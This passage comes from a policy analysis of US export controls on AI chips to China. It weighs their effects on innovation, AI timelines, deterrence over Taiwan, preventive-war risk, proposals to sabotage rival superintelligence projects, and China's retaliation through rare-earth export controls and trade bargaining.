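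Some forecasts of the damage were too gloomy. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that under a complete ban on chip sales to China, American companies would lose 18 percentage points of world market share and 37 per cent of their revenue within a few years, and would make deep cuts in research as a result. American companies still had about half of the world chip market in 2024, slightly more than in 2018, although Washington never imposed a complete ban, so this did not fully test the forecast.

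None of these figures measures innovation directly. A better test would compare the research spending and patents of American firms that sold heavily to China with those of similar firms that did not. It would also have to separate the effects of the controls from those of the AI boom. So far, the evidence suggests the controls cost some companies a lot of money but did not noticeably slow research on AI chips.

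ChinaTalk also argues that Nvidia and AMD are the only companies in the American AI industry that gain from chip exports to China. American model developers would face better-equipped rivals.

### How near is transformative AI?

Brookings argues that the right policy depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at all mental tasks. If it is only a few years away and requires the best chips, briefly delaying China could give the United States a permanent advantage. If it is distant, the controls shut American companies out of a huge market while Chinese chips improve. Sullivan and Tal Feldman also see the speed of AI progress as central, and favour tight controls if superintelligence is within reach.

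In February 2026 Brookings favoured looser controls because it thought AI had reached a plateau. Later progress has weakened that premise. By April Anthropic had Mythos, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and progress continued through the rest of the year. But rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is near, so the argument for looser controls still matters.

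A rough calculation shows how much timing can change the answer. Suppose, as before, that the controls first cut China's compute by a factor of 2.25 but may also make it grow faster than the 2.2-fold a year expected without them. The table shows China's compute under the controls as a percentage of what it would have been without them.

| Years from now | Growth stays at 2.2-fold | Growth rises to 2.5-fold | Growth rises to threefold |
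|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 57% | 83% |
| 5 | 44% | 84% | 210% |
| 10 | 44% | 160% | 990% |

If AI becomes decisive within two years, withholding chips leaves China with less compute in every case. At five years, the result depends on how strongly the controls stimulate Chinese industry. At ten years, even a modest stimulus leaves China with more compute than if Washington had kept selling. The ten-year figures are only illustrative, because no industry is likely to keep growing at the assumed rate for a decade.

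The H200 episode suggests that further sales would probably do little to slow China's own chipmakers, so the first column may be the best guide to a decision today. In that case, withholding chips helps even if transformative AI is far off, though policymakers have to weigh the benefit against lost revenue and the spread of Chinese software.

If AI speeds up its own development, short timelines further strengthen the case for withholding chips. Mast argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) that because AI helps improve AI, a country that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. A few months' delay would then be worth much more than it is now. But a lead in software can also fade quickly. ChinaTalk, for example, expects armed forces to respond to AI hacking by isolating their networks.

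Withholding has another advantage because nobody knows which timeline is right, and Washington can still allow sales later but cannot take back chips already sold. Huang would answer that a lost market is also hard to recover, because developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei may not return. By his own account, though, much of that shift has already happened.

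## Do the controls deter China from war, or make war more likely?

The controls probably do little to deter China from attacking Taiwan in the next few years, and public evidence does not suggest that they have made an attack more likely. To deter an attack, they would have to lower its chance of success, and so far their military effects have been small. They have had a clearer effect on trade, where China answered with its own controls on minerals that American weapons makers need, and Washington gave up some of its rules to restore supplies.

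### When does an attack look worthwhile?

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens penalties if it happens. American military doctrine uses both. It aims to deny an adversary benefits, impose penalties and encourage restraint, according to Wortzel's *Deterrence and the Industrial Base* (2025).

A simple model shows how the controls fit in. An attack looks worthwhile to a country's leaders if

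pV > C + S

Here p is the chance of success, V the value of winning, C the losses from fighting, and S the penalties that only an attack would trigger, such as new sanctions. Denial lowers p, and threats of punishment raise S.

Suppose V is 100, C is 40 and S starts at 30. A ban on AI chips that is already in force cannot also serve as a threat, so it uses up part of S. The table assumes peacetime controls have used up 20 of the 30.

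| Situation | p | pV | C + S | Does an attack look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.6 | 60 | 70 | No |
| Controls use up 20 of S | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Controls use up 20 of S and also lower p | 0.45 | 45 | 50 | No |

Controls already in force add no penalty for attacking, because they harm China whether or not it attacks. They can deter an attack only by lowering p. In this example, they have to lower p below 0.5 to make up for the penalties the US can no longer threaten because it has already imposed them.

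The actual controls have probably used up a much smaller share of S. China imported about $386 billion worth of chips in 2024, according to its customs figures, and the controls do not cover most of them. China would also risk its other trade and its assets abroad. But S depends on what Beijing expects. If Chinese leaders believed Washington would eventually cut off everything anyway, the threat to do so after an attack would no longer deter them.

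The controls have probably not lowered p much either. They seem to have delayed Chinese AI models by only about four months, and new models take time to improve weapons and operations. Because p is Chinese leaders' own estimate of their chances, an American advantage they don't know about cannot deter them. This is especially a problem with cyber weapons, because revealing a flaw in China's networks would help China fix it.

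The more Beijing wants Taiwan, the more denial matters. If Beijing valued Taiwan at 200 instead of 100, lowering its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45 would reduce its expected gain from war by 30 instead of 15. A sanction might reduce that gain by 15 in either case.

The model sets China's loss from staying at peace at zero, which may be wrong. Wortzel argues that Chinese leaders might fight even if they did not expect to win, because they consider it important to show that they carry out their threats. He cites Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 as cases where China used force partly to deter its opponents from going further. If staying at peace would mean a loss of N for Beijing, for instance after a Taiwanese declaration of independence, an attack looks worthwhile when pV + N exceeds C + S. In the last row of the table, an N of 6 would be enough. Wortzel adds that Chinese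 military thinkers believe they could keep a war from spreading, which might lead them to underestimate C.

### Would Taiwan's chip plants hold China back?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The "silicon shield" theory holds that this protects the island because China and the United States both depend too heavily on its plants to risk losing them. The plants could affect China's decision whether to attack by changing what it would lose, what it might capture and how the United States would respond.

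The controls have reduced what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, since TSMC can no longer make advanced AI chips for companies such as Huawei. Chinese factories still buy many other Taiwanese chips for phones, computers and cars, so China still has some reason to avoid war. Beijing may weaken that reason further. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad.

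Some critics think the controls make Taiwan a more valuable prize, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has more to gain from capturing a plant that makes them. But a captured plant might not work for long. Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States and elsewhere. They argue that China would have a stronger incentive to invade if TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely.

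Pham and Scholten base their argument on a broader study of trade and war, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*. The study compares international crises to see which combinations of conditions go with peace or escalation. It argues that trade in specialised inputs restrains countries more than ordinary trade does, because a conqueror cannot seize inputs made elsewhere. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits the claim that ordinary trade is a weaker restraint, since Russia invaded despite having a great deal of it to lose, and could redirect its energy exports. But few past crises involved a product whose supply was as concentrated as that of advanced chips, so there is only limited historical support for applying the theory to Taiwan.

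Beijing's interest in Taiwan is also much older than TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China wants unification regardless of the economic benefit, and that it would hardly be cutting its AI industry's ties to Taiwanese plants if it planned to capture those plants. The chip plants are therefore probably a small part of V.

Taiwan's chip plants matter more to the United States. Nvidia's next AI system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers and other partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This gives Washington a reason to intervene, which lowers China's chance of success, p. Suppose China would have an 80 per cent chance of winning against Taiwan alone and a 40 per cent chance if the United States intervened. If Beijing thinks intervention is 50 per cent likely, p is 0.6. If the chip plants raise that likelihood to 75 per cent, p falls to 0.5.

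Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the same dependence could be dangerous for the United States. It also makes Taiwan's chip plants a target for China. Because the controls keep most of the best Taiwanese chips out of China, destroying the plants would hurt American AI companies far more than Chinese ones. Once a war had started, Beijing might see little reason to spare the plants.

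The protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry may weaken as production moves to the United States. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, though the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment there will make much difference so soon. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes how Taiwan is also investing in drone swarms, which could help defeat an invasion even if other countries no longer needed its chips.

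### Might China strike before it falls further behind?

A country that expects its chances to get worse may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this preventive war. Suppose China's chance of success, p, is 0.75 and C + S is 70, so that an attack today has an expected gain of 5. If China expects p to fall to 0.65, an attack later would have an expected loss of 5, so it has a reason to attack now. If it expects p to rise to 0.85, the expected gain grows to 15 and it does better to wait.

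The controls could create pressure to attack early because they work slowly. Beijing learns at once that its future forces may be weaker, but its present forces are as strong as before. For some years, the controls might therefore give China a reason to attack sooner without making an attack any harder.

The usual precedent for controls leading to war is Japan in 1941. That summer the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan, which got about 80 per cent of its oil from America. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, which Pham and Scholten summarise, fits this case well. Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only as long as leaders expect it to continue, and that dependence becomes dangerous once they expect to lose access.

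China's position is less desperate than Japan's was. Japan's oil stocks shrank every day, while China's existing AI chips keep working and its factories make more each year. Japan could pump oil from captured wells, but China probably could not run captured chip plants without foreign help. The Japanese case still warns of how a government might react to a much broader embargo.

China's industrial growth is another reason for it to wait. Its shipyards have far more orders than those of the United States and its allies, its nuclear arsenal is expanding, and its engineers hope to have a working EUV machine by about 2030. Depleted American missile stocks should recover around the same time. That gives China a reason to act sooner, but the chip controls did not cause the shortage. Beijing would conclude that time was against it only if it believed that AI would outweigh its growing strength elsewhere.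 *Microchips and sneakers* (Zeng 2024) examines a related tension between the peaceful effect of trade and the danger from shifts in power.

Chinese leaders might come to believe this if the United States seemed close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways this could lead to preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If they are right, a successful American effort to stay ahead might tempt Washington to attack more than it would tempt Beijing. Their analysis rests on theories of past power shifts, because AGI has not yet caused one.

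CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) gives both sides a reason to be less alarmed. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which might take a long time or fail. The trailing country might therefore have options other than an immediate attack. CNAS also doubts that AGI is as central a goal for Chinese developers as for Silicon Valley, but it still expects a race to AGI to raise the risk of conflict.

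Chinese statements about the chip rules have mostly concerned trade. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its rule on remote access, the Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks. China's warnings of war have been about Taiwan. At their meeting in May 2026, Xi warned Trump that mishandling the Taiwan question could lead to conflict.

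China's military conduct follows the same pattern. It held large exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited the island in August 2022, and again after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024. No comparable exercise followed the chip rules of October 2022 or October 2023. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing does not treat chip controls as a reason for war, although Beijing would hide any plan for a surprise attack.

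### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some researchers have proposed deterring a race for superintelligence through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each country would be ready to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner lasting dominance. The name is based on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

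*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible ladder of escalation. A country might begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases it might destroy data centres or the factories that make their chips. The threat of such attacks is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. According to the paper, governments could improve both abilities.

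The threat applies only if the rival goes ahead, unlike a chip ban already in force, so it can influence the rival's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, whereas an ordinary race would speed them up.

A government may struggle to tell which project to stop, though. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but cannot show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Size is also a poor guide, since developers can train some leading models with a small fraction of the chips in the largest data centre. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss the one it feared.

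Better security for AI projects could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence over racing but warns that if these projects became well protected against covert sabotage, the threat to stop a rival's project would depend entirely on missile strikes. A country would then have to choose between accepting its rival's success and openly attacking a nuclear power.

China's most damaging option might be to attack TSMC's chip plants in Taiwan, which are well within range of its missiles. Existing American data centres would keep running, but their owners would struggle to expand them. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's chips add more than all earlier ones combined. Losing the plants could therefore slow American AI a lot within a year. An attack would also mean war over Taiwan, so a threat meant to prevent a catastrophe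 could lead to a catastrophic war.

Other proposals do not rely on sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurances between governments and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND report by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), similarly recommends preparing to withstand and counter AI-enabled attacks instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. CNAS takes a middle position, recommending channels for talking to China about AI but also an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project.

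### How China answered with minerals

China has so far answered American controls mainly with controls of its own. In December 2024, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium goes into military radars, germanium into infrared lenses and antimony into ammunition.

China's rare-earth controls of 2025 had a much greater effect. These metals go into small, powerful magnets for motors, missiles and aircraft. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the strongest magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences to export seven of the metals and the magnets that contain them.

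Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* presents this as a response to US chip controls. But the more immediate cause was the large tariffs on Chinese goods that President Trump had announced two days earlier. The chip controls may have contributed by leading Beijing to prepare a licensing system it could use when needed.

The link to US export controls is clearer for China's next round of restrictions. In late September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. On 9 October China widened its rare-earth controls and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Baskaran (2025) explains in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the new rules also applied to foreign products containing traces of Chinese rare earths. China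 had copied Washington's method of regulating chips made abroad.

The shortage affected American weapons makers. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a company making drone parts for the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China. Another company was offered samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, at 60 times the usual price. These cases show delays and higher costs for particular suppliers, but not how many fewer weapons the United States produced.

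Triolo says that all US missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, and that China is unlikely ever to license exports for American military use. This could hinder the planned expansion of missile production. But armed forces use only a small share of all magnets, so the Pentagon can stockpile them, pay very high prices or take supplies from civilian buyers. Critics raise the same objection to trying to cut off the PLA's chip supply. The objection is weaker for a few heavy rare earths, because almost nobody outside China can refine them.

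Washington responded by funding new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Triolo expects the whole effort to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take many years. He works for a consultancy and is a strong critic of the chip controls, so his estimate may be too high, but mines and refineries do take years to build.

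### Can Beijing deter further US controls?

China also won concessions with its mineral controls. In July 2025 the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling chip design software to China and said it would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. In November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October measures but kept its April licensing system in force.

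Both governments have since extended these suspensions to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The matching dates strongly suggest a bargain. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that the extensions came after a video call between trade negotiators, and that China extended its pauses on tariffs and port fees at the same time.

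| US step | Chinese response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and equipment controls, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets | US eased some chip controls in July |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls | Both sides suspended their measures |
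| Longer list of Chinese military companies, June 2026 | Export controls on 10 US firms | China tightened controls on drones in August, citing several US restrictions |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | China extended its suspension of the minerals ban |

Triolo predicts that the rare-earth controls will constrain American action against China for at least a decade. They may have done so in February 2026, when the Pentagon, under pressure from the White House, withdrew an updated list of Chinese military companies. But the Pentagon published a longer list on 8 June.

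China made a limited response two weeks later, imposing export controls on 10 American firms (Kok 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*). Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the measure largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports, but notes that it targets MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are meant to make America less dependent on China. The drone controls that followed also covered key components, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). These controls could matter more in a war because American drone makers have relied heavily on Chinese parts.

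China's response to the remote-access rule is the strongest evidence against Triolo's prediction. Washington issued the rule only a year after the truce and days before Trump and Xi were due to meet (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). On 24 November China still extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use exports until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). The minerals covered are gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite (Open Magazine, 2026, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*).

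Beijing can put enough pressure on Washington to make it delay or trade away some controls, but it has not stopped Washington from adding others. The evidence is still thin, because the Trump administration also wanted a wider trade deal and faced lobbying from Nvidia. A better test may come in early 2027, when both Chinese suspensions expire in January and the data centres that already serve large Chinese customers need US licences by mid-February.

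The deterrence model also explains why China might keep its mineral controls suspended. While they are suspended, China can threaten the United States with harm that Washington can still avoid. If China imposed them permanently, Washington would have less to lose from adding more chip controls, and more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

### Controls as a bargaining chip

The deals of 2025 show that Washington will trade away some of its controls. Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with, and warns that frequent changes make it hard for allies to plan. Bargaining weakens deterrence by denial. If Beijing expects to regain access by trading minerals, it has less reason to think its future forces will be short of computing power. But that expectation also makes a preventive war less attractive,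 since negotiating would do China far less damage than fighting.

In the known deals, Washington eased controls in return for minerals and calmer trade relations. It could instead try to protect Taiwan by selling China chips and threatening to stop if China attacked. These sales would restore some of S, but they would also help the PLA and so raise p. If they restored 5 points of S and raised p from 0.45 back to 0.6, the expected gain from an attack would be 60 and the losses 55, so an attack would look worthwhile again.

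Stopping chip sales would also take a long time to hurt China. A threat to stop servicing its chipmaking equipment would be stronger, because a cut-off might start to hurt within months and could also affect plants that make mature chips. But while servicing continued, it would help some Chinese plants make chips for Huawei, so the United States and its allies would have to decide which plants to support. Under the final version of the MATCH Act, Washington could permit servicing in peacetime and threaten to withdraw permission if China attacked.
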